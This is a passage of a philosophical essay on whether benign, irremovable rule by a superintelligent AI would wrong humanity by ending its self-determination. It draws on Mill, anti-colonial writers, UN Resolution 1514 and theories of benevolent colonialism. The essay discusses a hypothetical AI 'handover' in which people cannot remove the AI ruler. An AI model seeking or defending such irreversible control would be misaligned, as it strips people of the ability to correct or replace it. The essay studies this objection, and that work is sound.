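# Collective self-determination as an objection to benign AI rule

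## What the objection says

A people has collective self-determination when it decides its own political form and common affairs without outside control. The objection is that even if a superintelligent artificial intelligence (AI), one far abler than any human being, governed humankind well, people would lose something of great worth because they would no longer decide their common affairs themselves. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, similarly rejected the good despot as a political ideal, and opponents of colonial empires denied that an efficient foreign administration could make up for the loss of a people's own government. The question is now a practical one because AI developers disagree about whether control should ever pass to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who describe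 support for such a step among some staff at the company Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the step in a post reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). OpenAI, a rival company, also opposes it in *People must remain in control of the future*.

### A well-governed world

In a hypothetical case set some decades from now, a coastal town must either build a wall against the rising sea or move inland. The AI that governs the world reads what every resident has to say, works out the tides and the costs, and decides that the town will move. It pays generously for each house, rebuilds the old church and publishes its reasons in plain words. Nobody could have made a better decision. Elsewhere the AI sets taxes, writes criminal law and settles disputes over river water. Under its rule nobody starves, no state fights another, and people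 worship, publish and complain as they like. But the residents could have stayed by the sea only if the AI had agreed, and no vote, court or revolt could have changed its decision or replaced the AI with another ruler.

Benign AI rule is government by an AI that is competent, well-meaning and secure in power, and that its subjects cannot remove. People in the AI industry call the step that would lead to it "handover". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes the people who would live under it as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer choose. Teslo also doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. The objection sets this doubt aside and assumes that the AI makes no serious mistakes, wants what is good for its subjects, and will not change its aims or come under the control of thieves or tyrants.

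This large concession removes most of the usual arguments for self-government. Elections let people remove a bad ruler, for example, but the ruler here isn't bad. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* extends the point to the rule of law, which it treats as mostly a response to incomplete trust in government. Fixed rules give the wrong result in some cases, so there seems little reason to bind a benevolent and superintelligent ruler with them. The point of conceding so much is to rule out bad results as the explanation if something is still missing under sound laws and a trustworthy ruler.

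The scenario also assumes that the AI itself rules. If a company governed through an obedient AI, that would be a human oligarchy. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) gives a rough test for telling the cases apart: an agent very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could act otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. Many of today's systems are partly tools of the firms that run them, but no one controls the AI that moved the town.

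### The terms

*Good government* serves the interests and protects the rights of those it rules, whoever exercises it. In a block of flats, a landlord who mends the lift, charges fair rents and stays out of the tenants' private business provides something like it. *Self-government* is government of a group by its own members, through institutions they control, as when the residents own the building and elect a committee that they can dismiss. Either can exist without the other, since the committee may let the roof leak for years and the landlord may run the building faultlessly.

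The "rights" that a good government protects have to be personal rights only, such as those to life, property, free speech and a fair trial. If they included a right to self-government, no AI could govern well without letting its subjects vote it out, and the objection would succeed by definition.

*Collective self-determination* includes both self-government and the choice of political form. Residents exercise it on a small scale when they decide whether to have a committee, a rota or a hired manager, and no outside owner can overrule them. Lazar thinks it requires more than a formal right to decide. For him, social equality requires an equal opportunity to shape the shared terms of life, while collective self-determination requires that enough people actually shape them, in accordance with their values. A democracy in which hardly anyone takes part also fails that standard. Anyone who presses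 the objection must therefore compare benign AI rule with self-government as people actually practise it, including their apathy.

A *people* is a group whose members cooperate in shared political institutions and so can act and decide as one body. The citizens of a small town, who pay into one budget and elect one council, illustrate this on a small scale. The passengers on a crowded train are not a people, even if their interests coincide. Lazar draws a similar distinction between groups, which have some internal structure such as rules for membership or decision, and aggregates, which have none. For example, the company Meta is a group, while the users of Facebook are an aggregate.

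A people has *authorship* of its laws and policies when they come from its own members' decisions. Flatmates who agree on a cleaning rota are its authors. They would not be if their landlord had set the same rota, even though the kitchen would be just as clean.

Whether that difference matters depends on the kind of value authorship has. *Instrumental value* is the value something has only because of what it brings about, like the value of a bus ticket. *Intrinsic value*, which some philosophers call "final value", is the value something has for its own sake. Many people value friendship in this way, and would not want to lose an old friend who could no longer do them favours.

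A *pro tanto reason* has real weight, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to go. A man who breaks that promise to help an injured cyclist does the right thing, but he still owes his friend an apology.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the objection runs as follows.

1. A people has a claim to be the author of its common affairs.
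2. Humankind, or the peoples within it, hold that claim against any ruler, an AI included.
3. Under benign AI rule they would not be the authors of their common affairs.
4. Authorship has value apart from its results.
5. Nothing outweighs that value, and the people have not given it up by consent.

So benign AI rule would be a grave loss or a wrong, even if it governed well.

If a people has a claim to something, in the sense used in step 1, others owe it to them and wrong them by taking it away. To support the idea that peoples have a claim to authorship, Lazar suggests a presumption that the more pervasive and important an institution is in a group's life, the more it matters that authority over it should stem from that group. Few institutions affect as much of life as a government does, and the AI in the scenario would affect more of it than any government so far.

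Step 2 applies the claim to a new holder, humankind, and a new kind of ruler, an AI, and one might question either. Humankind has few institutions through which it can act as one body, so the step also mentions the peoples within it. Colonial governors were human beings who set their own nation above another, whereas an AI belongs to no nation. Perhaps people hold the claim only against one another, much as nobody has a claim against the weather.

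A thought experiment in Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) counts against this reply. In "Pre-Emptopolis", people spend most of their time in a digital world whose software makes forbidden acts impossible. A user who tries to assault another cannot do so. There is no law to obey and no need to coerce anyone. Yet it still makes sense to ask what gives the designers the right to choose which acts to permit. Lazar adds that the question would remain if algorithms alone governed the place and no designers were still alive. Governing, in Lazar's sense, means settling on, implementing and if necessary enforcing the norms of an institution or community. An AI can do this, unlike the weather. The example shows that an AI ruler needs a right to rule, but leaves open whether an AI could have one.

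Step 3 is open to dispute, even though the AI decides and nobody can reverse its decisions. A defender of benign AI rule will point out that the AI read every letter from the town, so the residents influenced the result. Lazar thinks this kind of influence is too little. In his view, a people lacks self-determination if its norms are "decided for us, not by us" or if it cannot hold its ruler to account. His example is the Oversight Board that Facebook created to review its decisions about users' posts. The Board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but its power comes from a unilateral decision by the company, and Lazar concludes that it lacks authority to govern.

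Most of the controversy is about step 4. If authorship had only instrumental value, because voters catch mistakes and restrain the powerful, it would have no value under the stipulations, since the AI already secures those benefits. The objection therefore needs a case in which the results are right but something is still wrong. Lazar describes one from the COVID-19 pandemic. Smartphone apps could help trace the contacts of infected people, but to work well on most phones they needed a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which favoured privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance and objects that they made the decision for everyone, when it belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

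Many readers will share that reaction, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Google and Apple have shareholders and make mistakes, so the unease may be ordinary distrust, which the scenario rules out. Lazar also doesn't try to derive the value of collective self-determination from anything deeper. In the lecture on the Algorithmic City, Lazar treats it as part of the "bedrock", along with individual liberty and relational equality, and says that democratic institutions constitute it as well as serve it. The lecture contains no proof that self-determination is valuable in itself.

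Step 5 contains two claims, and either could fail alone. One concerns whether the loss of authorship outweighs the benefits of AI rule. If benign AI rule ended war and most disease, those benefits might justify the loss. Lazar accepts that unaccountable power can sometimes be justified, as when a government assumes emergency powers against a grave and urgent threat. Outside such emergencies, he wants rulers to resolve the objections to their power by submitting to proper procedures and obtaining authority from the governed. If they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice, it doesn't matter that the good they do would have outweighed the objections. The alternative to benign AI rule may be a people that governs itself with an excellent AI adviser, in which case only the *extra* benefit of letting the AI rule can count in favour of doing so.

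The other claim in step 5 is about consent. Delegation means giving a task to an agent whom one can watch, overrule and dismiss. The subjects of benign AI rule cannot remove the ruler, so such rule could begin only with an irrevocable transfer of authority. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that consent would stay meaningful even if the constitution allowed people to end the AI's rule. On its account, legitimate authority rests on conditional authorisation within a community of relative equals. Once people regard an agent as superintelligent, nobody seems qualified to resist its judgement, and deference becomes blind. This worry is about how people would behave, so a population that remained willing to challenge the AI might avoid the problem.

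### A wrong, or only a cost

The phrase "a grave loss or a wrong" covers a weak conclusion and a much stronger one. The weak conclusion is that benign AI rule involves a real loss, which is a pro tanto reason against it even if the AI governs well. The strong conclusion is that such rule is wrong, all things considered, and that nobody should bring it about.

The weak conclusion rests mainly on steps 3 and 4, plus enough of step 2 to establish that humankind or its peoples can be authors of their affairs at all. It does not require a claim in the sense of step 1, because people can lose something valuable that nobody owed them. It also still holds if step 5 fails. People who willingly sell their childhood home still lose it, even though they are not wronged and may have made an excellent bargain.

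A defender of the strong conclusion needs all five steps. The claim in steps 1 and 2 explains who would be wronged, and step 4 explains why that claim still stands when the AI produces better results than the people would. A philosopher who thinks rights are independent of value might not need step 4, but would then have to say what grounds the right, since protection against bad government cannot ground it when the AI governs well. Both parts of step 5 must hold, so an opponent can grant that authorship is highly valuable and still reject the strong conclusion by arguing that the benefits are greater or that the people agreed to AI rule. To reject the weak conclusion as well, the opponent has to deny that authorship has any value of its own or show that people could keep it under a ruler they cannot remove.

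The steps leave open how serious the loss would be, since something can have intrinsic value but not much of it. The objection is separate from the complaint of domination, which is about being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it.

People who agree that AI should not rule can disagree about how strong the objection is. In a post quoted by Castro, Amodei writes that a society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient, which is the strong conclusion if "never" is taken literally. Lazar makes the weaker claim that the objections to power apply even when someone uses it for noble ends, but are pro tanto, meaning that the good it does might override them.

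## Good government and self-government in Mill and in anti-colonial politics

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill rejected a common British saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He called this a "radical and most pernicious misconception of what good government is". His reply is relevant to benign AI rule because he grants the despot almost everything that such rule assumes.

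### The good despot

Mill begins by supposing that the despot rules perfectly, with good laws, able men in every post, fair courts and light taxes. He then points out that the king would have to know what every official in every district was doing, with only the same twenty-four hours a day that a labourer has, or else find subordinates whom he could trust to know it for him. Mill sets aside this difficulty, which a superintelligent AI would not face, and is left with a single ruler of "superhuman mental activity" in charge of everything and "a mentally passive people" beneath him.

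Mill next considers the ruled, who have no say in their common affairs because a will other than their own decides everything and the law forbids them to disobey it. In his view, few people reason hard about something when their thinking can change nothing. Even under a mild despot, only those with a reputation for superiority could hope that the government would hear of their suggestions. Mill admits that families will still manage their own business, a few scholars will pursue science for its uses or for pleasure, and officials will learn the rules of administration. But he expects everyone else to understand public affairs about as well as people understand a craft whose tools they have never handled.

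Mill thinks good despotism also damages character. "The food of feeling is action", he writes, and people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. Even religion shrinks into a private matter between believers and their Maker. Once the government has met their material needs, people turn to private amusements. The nation then declines and is often conquered. Mill therefore considers a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in a fairly advanced country, because it saps people's energy more. In his example, nearly two generations of mild slavery under Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

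Mill considers whether a despot could avoid all this by ruling lightly. Such a despot would permit a free press, leave local business to local people and consult an elected council, while keeping the power to tax and legislate. Political life would revive, and public opinion would sometimes turn against him. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king. If he refused, he would have to crush the opposition or live in lasting conflict with his subjects, a conflict Mill expects him to lose. The AI in the scenario resembles this despot, since people may publish and complain as they like. But it cannot lose, so the conflict might go on. Or people might stop arguing with a ruler that is always right and become as passive as Mill feared.

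Nearly every step in Mill's argument concerns an effect of despotism on its subjects. Mill calls "the improvement of the people themselves" the principal element of good government, so a despot who leaves his subjects dull and selfish has not governed well, however fair his courts. Mill thus ends up rejecting the supposition he began by granting, that a despot could govern well. A defender of benign AI rule can reply that if passivity is bad for people, a competent and well-meaning AI would notice and act, perhaps by giving towns real decisions to make about their schools and buses. Mill has a good rejoinder, which is that this remedy works only by giving back part of the self-government that the AI had replaced. Mock parliaments would not be enough, in his view, because people exert themselves to get practical results.

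That last claim is psychological, and Mill offers little evidence for it. He appeals to "the whole testimony of history" and to a picture of stagnant Asia that few historians would now accept. His reasoning also implies that a single voter in a country of fifty million, who can change almost nothing, should be nearly as passive as a despot's subject. Mill answered that citizens should also serve on juries and in parish offices, where they do make decisions. This answer defends a demanding kind of self-government that most democracies practise only in part.

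Mill comes closer to valuing self-government apart from its effects when he says that the subjects of a light-handed despot could never forget that they held their liberty "on sufferance" and were "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". This describes their standing, which the master's prudence or indulgence would not change. But Mill stresses that the subjects cannot forget their standing, as if the harm lay in their awareness of it.

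The other passage, from Mill's *The subjection of women* (1869), is stronger. Mill asks what citizen of a free country would give up freedom in return for "good and skilful administration". Even if a people could be administered well under a will not their own, he suggests, "the consciousness of working out their own destiny" would make up for a good deal of crude and imperfect government. He therefore prefers self-government even where a foreign or despotic government would administer better. But Mill calls this consciousness a compensation to the citizen's "feelings", as one would expect from a utilitarian, who judges institutions by the happiness they bring. The passage leaves unclear what people would lack if rigged elections gave them the same feelings. Taking "consciousness" to mean knowledge would solve this problem, since people can know that they govern themselves only if they do.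 On either reading, Mill makes the point only in a rhetorical question, in a book about the position of women.

### Foreign rulers and freedom as a gift

In *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, the eighteenth chapter of *Considerations*, Mill turns to places like India, whose rulers, unlike a native despot, came from abroad. He argues that foreigners do not share the people's feelings. They learn slowly, and never completely, what any capable native knows almost by instinct. They depend on local informants without knowing whom to trust, and they tend to trust whoever is most servile. The people find it hard to believe that strangers mean them any good.

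Making the governors answer to voters at home does not help. Responsibility to the governed, Mill writes, is "the greatest of all securities for good government", but responsibility to somebody else is as likely to do harm as good. The English public knew little about India, and when it did interfere it nearly always picked the wrong issue. For example, some people demanded optional Bible lessons in government schools and could not see that Hindu parents would take this for an attempt to convert their children. English settlers had friends and newspapers at home to press their complaints. English philanthropists who took up an Indian cause had probably heard of it from a deposed prince or a group of landlords, because the poor could not reach them.

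This is the background to Mill's line that "government of one people by another does not and cannot exist". In context, he means that a whole people cannot look after the good of another, and can at most appoint capable men to do so or else run the place for profit, as "a human cattle farm". His claim is about attention, though out of context it sounds like one about who makes the laws. An AI that read every letter and had no settlers to please would have none of these failings. Only the suspicion might remain, because people might doubt the AI's good intentions even when they had no reason to.

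Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) seems to give the self-determination objection better support. Mill argues that, as a rule, a free country may not send troops to help another people overthrow its own tyrant. He thinks a people that does not love liberty enough to win it from its own oppressors will soon lose it again, so the liberty that others bestow "will have nothing real, nothing permanent". In the struggle, people grow attached to what they have fought for and learn to put their country's interest above their own. Mill considers the reply that nobody can learn the virtues of free citizens under slavery, so a people must be free before it can become fit for freedom. He admits that this would settle the matter if intervention did make people free.

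The rule does not apply when the oppressor is foreign, or when foreign troops keep a local one in power. Mill's example is Hungary, whose rising against Austria seemed likely to succeed until Russia helped crush it. A people may love freedom and still lose to a much larger army, so its defeat does not show that it was unfit for freedom. Mill thinks outside help can then be honourable, because it restores a balance that other outsiders have upset.

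Mill again relies on a forecast when he argues that a people must win its own freedom. He expects institutions that people did not fight for to collapse or become empty forms. If they lasted and people learned to use them, he would have no objection left, so his argument does not rest on the value of authorship, though it resembles one that does. The forecast applies to benign AI rule in one respect. Nobody can remove the AI, so no struggle against it could succeed, and its subjects would lose the experience through which Mill thought peoples learned to be free.

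### Mill's exception

All of this applied only to peoples whom Mill regarded as civilised. *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, an extract from the same essay, gives two reasons for treating other peoples differently. "Barbarians" will not keep rules that depend on reciprocity, and they are still at a stage where conquest by foreigners is likely to benefit them. Mill suggests that Gaul and Spain were better off for having belonged to the Roman Empire. In the chapter on dependencies, he calls foreign rule over such peoples "as legitimate as any other", provided that it does most to help them towards a higher stage of civilisation. Although the same book rejects good despotism as an ideal for Britain, Mill recommends it for India, arguing that a civilised country ought to be able to supply good despots constantly, whereas a native dynasty produces one only now and then.

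Mill spent most of his working life in the London offices of the East India Company, which governed much of India until the British government took over its powers in 1858. He retired that year, as *Mill on Equality, Law, Education* notes. In a recollection printed in *Mill on Politics & Society*, he valued the work for teaching him the necessity of compromise and for making him "merely one wheel in a machine". His chapter on dependencies is partly a defence of his old employer. He thought the best arrangement available for India was a permanent body of trained administrators with no duty except to the people it governed, and he predicted that abolishing it would harm both countries. But he conceded that "Real good government is not compatible with the conditions of the case".

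Scholars disagree about how much of an imperialist this makes him. *Utilitarianism and Empire*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses an essay by Jennifer Pitts, who contends that Mill and his father James turned utilitarianism into a theory of empire, which it had not been for its founder, Jeremy Bentham. Beaumont and Li (2022), in *J. S. Mill's Anti-Imperialist Defence of Empire*, distinguish having an empire from acquiring one. On their reading, Mill allowed a civilised state to rule another people to prepare it for self-government, but not to start a war for that purpose. Two other articles also make him seem less imperialist. *John Stuart Mill and the practice of colonial rule in India* (2020) presents him as "uncertain and anxious" about how the British actually ruled, and *Tolerant Imperialism* credits him with wanting to protect Indians' legal rights and conflicting opinions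 without remaking Indians in a Western image. On all these readings, Mill still made the exception, because he thought that a people's claim to govern itself depended on its stage of development and that outsiders could judge the stage.

Even if all human beings looked like Mill's "barbarians" beside a superintelligence, his exception would not justify permanent AI rule over people who had governed themselves for centuries. His test was whether a people could make representative institutions work, not whether someone else could govern it better, and many societies already pass. He also required the despot to prepare his subjects for freedom and to regard his own rule as temporary, and a permanent AI ruler would not meet that requirement. At most, his argument would support a guardian that trained people for self-government and then withdrew.

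### The slogan

The best-known statement of the objection was about Ireland. In 1905 Ireland sent members to the Parliament in London, but many Irish voters wanted Home Rule, a parliament of their own in Dublin. The Liberal leader, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, supported them, although some of his colleagues feared that saying so would lose votes in the coming election. In a speech at Stirling on 23 November, reproduced in part in the biography *Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman*, he advised Irish nationalists to accept administrative improvements and any instalment of representative control, so long as these were consistent with Home Rule and led up to it. He said that good administration was good in itself, but that good government could "never be a substitute for government by the people themselves".

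In context, the sentence is a warning against settling too early. Campbell-Bannerman gives no argument for it, and he goes on to predict that Ireland, now "disaffected" and "impoverished", would become a contented part of the Empire. Lord Rosebery, a former Liberal prime minister, declared two days later that he could not serve under that banner, partly because he disagreed about what would promote the welfare of the Irish. Irishmen already voted for the Parliament that ruled them, and in that sense took part in governing themselves. So by "the people themselves" Campbell-Bannerman must have meant the Irish as a separate people, who were a minority within a larger electorate.

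He became prime minister the next month. A year later Dadabhai Naoroji, an 81-year-old former member of the British Parliament, used the sentence against him. Naoroji was presiding over the Calcutta meeting of the Indian National Congress, the main organisation of Indian nationalists. According to the news report *The Indian Congress*, ten thousand people attended, and Campbell-Bannerman's remark was the keynote of the address. Naoroji pointed out that the Boers, whom Britain had recently defeated in South Africa, were getting self-government and that Russian peasants had obtained a parliament, the Duma. He argued that Britain's Indian fellow citizens surely had a better claim.

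His own case for self-government, or *swaraj*, relied heavily on results. *Dadabhai Naoroji and the Evolution of the Demand for Swaraj* (Patel, 2013) traces it back to Naoroji's "drain theory" of the 1860s. Indian taxes paid for imperial wars and for the salaries of British officials, who took much of the money home. India was therefore losing wealth that a government of Indians would have spent there. In two letters to Campbell-Bannerman early in 1906, Naoroji called self-government "a matter of life and death" for India. He cited Mysore, an indebted and distressed state that he said had prospered after the British restored its Indian dynasty. He still wanted India to remain under the British crown, which some nationalists thought far too mild. According to Scroll.in, the Bengali daily *Sandhya* found his definition of swaraj timid.

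The Spectator, a London weekly, replied within days in *Self-Government for India* (1906). The article accepts the maxim "without demur" for the English-speaking peoples and most European nations, and goes further by saying that they can get good government only through self-government. For Asia, it gives the maxim an "absolute and complete denial". It argues that Asian peoples had flourished only under absolute rulers, wanted justice and security rather than votes, and would vote against representative institutions if someone explained the system to them.

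The Spectator's reply is contemptuous of Asians, and it also changes the subject. Campbell-Bannerman had said that good government could not replace self-government, and the Spectator answered that self-government would not produce good government in India. Both claims could be true, in which case Indians would have faced a painful choice that the magazine had no evident right to make for them. Its imaginary ballot makes this difficulty plainer, because if the wishes of Indians counted, the British could have asked them. The editorial also credits control from London with keeping the Indian government honest, but Mill, who had worked in London on the government of India, thought that such control did little good.

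People kept quoting the sentence after the quarrel ended, usually shortening it and sometimes attributing it to someone else. Popik's *Good government is no substitute for self-government* records a 2024 social media post that attributes the sentence to Gandhi.

### Quezon and Nkrumah

Manuel Quezon led the campaign for Philippine independence from the United States. In *Speech of President Quezon on Civil Liberties, December 9, 1939*, he confirmed with pride that he had once said he would rather have "a government run like hell by Filipinos" than one "run like heaven by Americans". He was answering a speaker who had warned that Filipinos might lose their liberties after independence. In that form, the remark closely fits step 4 of the objection, since it treats the worse government as preferable because of who runs it.

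A longer version of the remark includes a reason. According to The Long View's *That most famous phrase* (2025), a newspaper column that relies on Alfredo Saulo's 1978 reference work on Quezon, the original continued "because no matter how bad, a Filipino government might be improved". A letter by mlq3 (2007), in *Remembering Quezon*, gives the same wording and dates the remark to about 1922. In this version, Quezon argues that Filipinos could correct a bad government of their own, which in time might become better than the one they had. This is a sensible argument for self-rule, but it has less force against an AI that already governs well and corrects its own rare mistakes. In the 1939 speech Quezon also refused to concede that Filipinos had enjoyed more freedom under the Americans, so he never quite accepted the trade-off that his phrase describes.

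Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, told his fellow nationalists to "seek ye first the political kingdom". Getachew, in *Slavery and Self-Determination in Anti-Colonial Nationalist Thought*, takes this to mean that political autonomy comes before other rights. Nkrumah complained that Western politicians had proclaimed fundamental freedoms for everyone and then explained that these did not apply to the "enslaved world". Without a government of their own, colonial subjects had nobody to secure such freedoms for them. The saying adapts a verse from the Gospel of Matthew in which Jesus promises everything else to those who first seek the kingdom of God, so it too presents independence at least partly as a means to other goods. Nnamdi Azikiwe, later the first president of Nigeria, went further in 1943 when he called political autonomy "the summum bonum of political existence",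 the highest good in politics. This is about as plain a statement of intrinsic value as the movement produced, though the objection doesn't require political autonomy to be the highest good.

### Readiness and Resolution 1514

Mill's exception lasted a long time in international law. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, placed certain territories under the supervision of European powers because they contained "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves". The UN Charter of 1945 kept the idea for its trust territories, which were to advance gradually towards self-government or independence. It set no date for this, and it did not mention independence for most other colonies.

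On 14 December 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected this approach. Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, passed by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The Assembly called for immediate steps to transfer power to the peoples of all dependent territories. It declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

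How much this rules out depends on how one reads the word "pretext". A cautious reader might say that the Assembly condemned only insincere appeals to unreadiness. Such appeals were suspect because the colonial powers set the standard, judged whether a colony had met it and often profited from the delay. The American political scientist Ralph Bunche had complained in 1936 that this "new moral philosophy" could keep a people in subjection more or less permanently. Getachew reads the resolution more broadly, as saying that a people's right to govern itself does not depend on any assessment of its development. The call for immediate steps supports her reading, because it makes no exception for colonies that were really unready. The choice of reading matters for benign AI rule because a well-meaning AI would not use unreadiness as a pretext. Only the broader reading protects people whom an honest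 and accurate judge has found to be bad at governing themselves.

The dispute over whether self-determination was a right at all had lasted a decade. Opponents in the UN Commission on Human Rights argued that only individuals, not groups, could have rights. Britain's representative held that self-determination was only a principle, which had to give way to other questions of politics and security. The supporters won a committee vote by 33 to 12, with 13 abstentions, and the right of all peoples to self-determination became Article 1 of both human rights covenants of 1966. This shows that many states came to recognise a claim like the one in step 1, but not what justifies the claim. The supporters themselves often defended it as a prerequisite for enjoying other human rights.

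### Colonial rule as slavery

Many opponents of empire compared colonial rule with slavery. Bentham had already used the language of slavery in discussing colonies. W. E. B. Du Bois, the African-American scholar, made the comparison in legal terms in 1945. He wrote that under the new United Nations, at least 750 million people in the colonies would have no rights that white people were "bound to respect". The words come from the Dred Scott decision of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court held that black Americans could not be citizens.

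Getachew finds three complaints in the comparison. The first is exclusion, as in colonial Kenya, where 20,000 European settlers elected eleven members of the legislative council while an appointed missionary represented three million Africans. The second is domination, since colonial officials were not accountable to the people they ruled. The third is exploitation, since taxes and the loss of land drove Africans to work in mines and on plantations, and some governments conscripted labour. When the colonial powers objected at the UN that nobody owned the inhabitants of a colony, India and Poland replied that arbitrary power, the denial of dignity and the exploitation of labour made the experience similar to slavery.

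The comparison matters because a slave's complaint does not depend only on treatment. A slave whose master provides good food, light work and a doctor is better off than most slaves but is still a slave, and only emancipation changes that. Opponents of colonial rule reasoned the same way about empire. If the wrong lay in the standing of the colonised, better governors, fairer taxes and more schools could not remedy it, and the colonial powers had to leave. Mill makes a similar point about despots at home when he writes of the legal slaves of an indulgent master.

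The comparison with slavery only partly fits a ruler that excludes nobody from the courts, takes no profit and forces no one to work. Much of the horror of slavery comes from things that benign AI rule leaves out, and using the word can suggest that they are present. The AI's subjects would choose their own jobs, homes and partners, which slaves could not do. But they would still live as they do by permission of a ruler nobody can dismiss. A critic of the objection will say that this is too little to be called slavery. That may be right, but there may still be something wrong with such rule.

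### Three claims in one slogan

People who say that good government is no substitute for self-government may mean any of three things, and whether Campbell-Bannerman's "never" is justified depends on which one they mean.

People who say that good government is no substitute for self-government may mean that self-rule improves people. This is Mill's main argument, and it implies that good government has a serious defect as long as its subjects stay passive. But if a ruler could keep them alert and public-spirited by other means, good government would be a substitute after all. The argument still counts against benign AI rule, because an AI could make excellent decisions for a century and leave people who had forgotten how to make their own.

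They may mean that outsiders rule badly, whether from ignorance, as Mill thought, or because they take the country's wealth, as Naoroji argued. Colonial history offers much evidence for this, but that evidence does not count against a ruler that is competent and well-meaning by definition.

They may instead mean that being ruled by another is itself an injury, however well the ruler governs. Only this claim makes "never" literally true, and step 4 of the objection needs something like it. Azikiwe's "highest good" and the comparison with slavery come closest to it. But these writers had little need to defend it separately. A Kenyan farmer in the 1930s who had lost his land, paid a tax that forced him into wage labour and had no vote did not need to work out which grievance would remain if the British removed the others. Testing the claim would require a colony whose rulers had governed it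 well.

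## Whether well-run colonial rule wronged the people it governed

No empire on record governed well enough to test whether good colonial rule still wrongs its subjects, so philosophers imagine one that did. They start from an ordinary colony and remove the massacres, forced labour, theft of land and racial laws. The governor of this imagined colony, called the benevolent coloniser, keeps honest courts and spends taxes on the people who pay them, but a foreign state sent him without asking anyone who lives there. If his subjects still have a complaint, it must be that he rules them at all.

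Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, describes this as a search for a wrong "per se", one that colonialism would involve even without the killing and enslaving. He says several philosophers have looked for one, including Massimo Renzo, who bases the complaint on a people's capacity to act for itself. Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, ask instead which of the actual wrongs was most fundamental. They answer that colonisers thought the colonised incapable of managing their own affairs, and that this belief encouraged economic injustice and humiliation. Weltman replies that some terrible colonial ventures began without this belief. The charter that James I granted for Virginia called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages", but it also let the colonists mint coins to trade with them, which would be unlikely if the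 inhabitants were thought incapable of managing their own affairs. Whoever is right, a benevolent coloniser could think his subjects capable and still rule them.

Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, argues that something must have been wrong with the continuing relationship between colony and empire, however it started. Conquest alone cannot explain the wrong, because nearly every state began that way. France conquered Normandy and Languedoc in the thirteenth century, and nobody thinks it must now give them up. The passage of time does not explain why colonies are different, since Britain conquered Ireland long before the United States took the Southwest from Mexico. Stilz therefore tests three accounts of what was wrong with the relationship itself.

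### Reformed empires

The instrumentalist account is that colonised peoples had a claim to independence because their rulers treated them unjustly. Allen Buchanan defended a theory of this kind in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004). In his view, a state may rule a population if it does a credible job of protecting everyone's most basic human rights, by means that respect those rights. These rights include life, physical security, subsistence, a fair legal process, and freedom of religion, expression and association. They don't always include the vote, since he thinks an undemocratic state can be legitimate where democracy is infeasible or would endanger other rights. He holds that a group acquires a claim to independence only as a remedy, when its government persists in serious injustices such as genocide or massive violations of basic rights.

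A theory that makes self-determination a remedy for atrocity explains why the worst colonial regimes were wrong without any further premise. In the Congo Free State, the private property of King Leopold of Belgium until 1908, officials held men's families hostage until the men had collected their quota of wild rubber. As many as half the inhabitants died under his rule.

Stilz thinks attempts to reform other empires expose a gap in instrumentalism. From the late nineteenth century, groups such as the British Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society campaigned against lynching and forced labour without questioning colonial rule itself. A French opponent of forced labour wrote in 1934 that he wished to "purify" colonisation because he accepted its justice in general. The League of Nations set up a commission, often staffed by former colonial administrators, that publicised abuses and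 required annual reports from the powers that held its mandates. These reforms fell far short. But if an empire had carried them all out, instrumentalists would have to say that its subjects had no claim to independence, because on their view it makes no difference whether the government that protects people's rights is their own or a foreign one.

Buchanan might answer with his further condition that a state is not legitimate if it came into being by destroying or displacing a legitimate state through a serious injustice. Ypi points out in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* that we can't call a takeover usurpation until we know whether the previous rulers were entitled to rule. If the test is how well those rulers protected human rights, an empire that overthrew a harsh local king was not a usurper. If the test is something else, Buchanan needs a value that his theory does not supply. Buchanan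 also suggests 1945 as a cut-off date for such claims, and the European empires had already taken their colonies by then.

A committed instrumentalist can accept all this and conclude that a fully reformed empire would have wronged nobody. Stilz acknowledges that some will. She has no argument that would force them to give up this view, and relies on her expectation that most people will find even benevolent colonialism objectionable. The instrumentalist also has a good explanation for this reaction, which is that subjects of a reformed empire had no means of making the reforms last. A new governor or a fall in the price of rubber could have ended them. That is a powerful reason to want independence in real life, but it doesn't apply to the benevolent coloniser, who by definition will not reverse his reforms.

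### Annexation with the vote

The democratic account holds that colonial rule wrongs people by denying them the vote. Indians in the 1890s had some seats on local and provincial councils but no national legislature to elect, so others made their laws. On this account, that wronged them whether or not an independent India would have protected human rights any better than Britain did. Defenders of the account often say that excluding some adults from voting brands them as inferior, or treats their opinions and interests as worth less than other people's.

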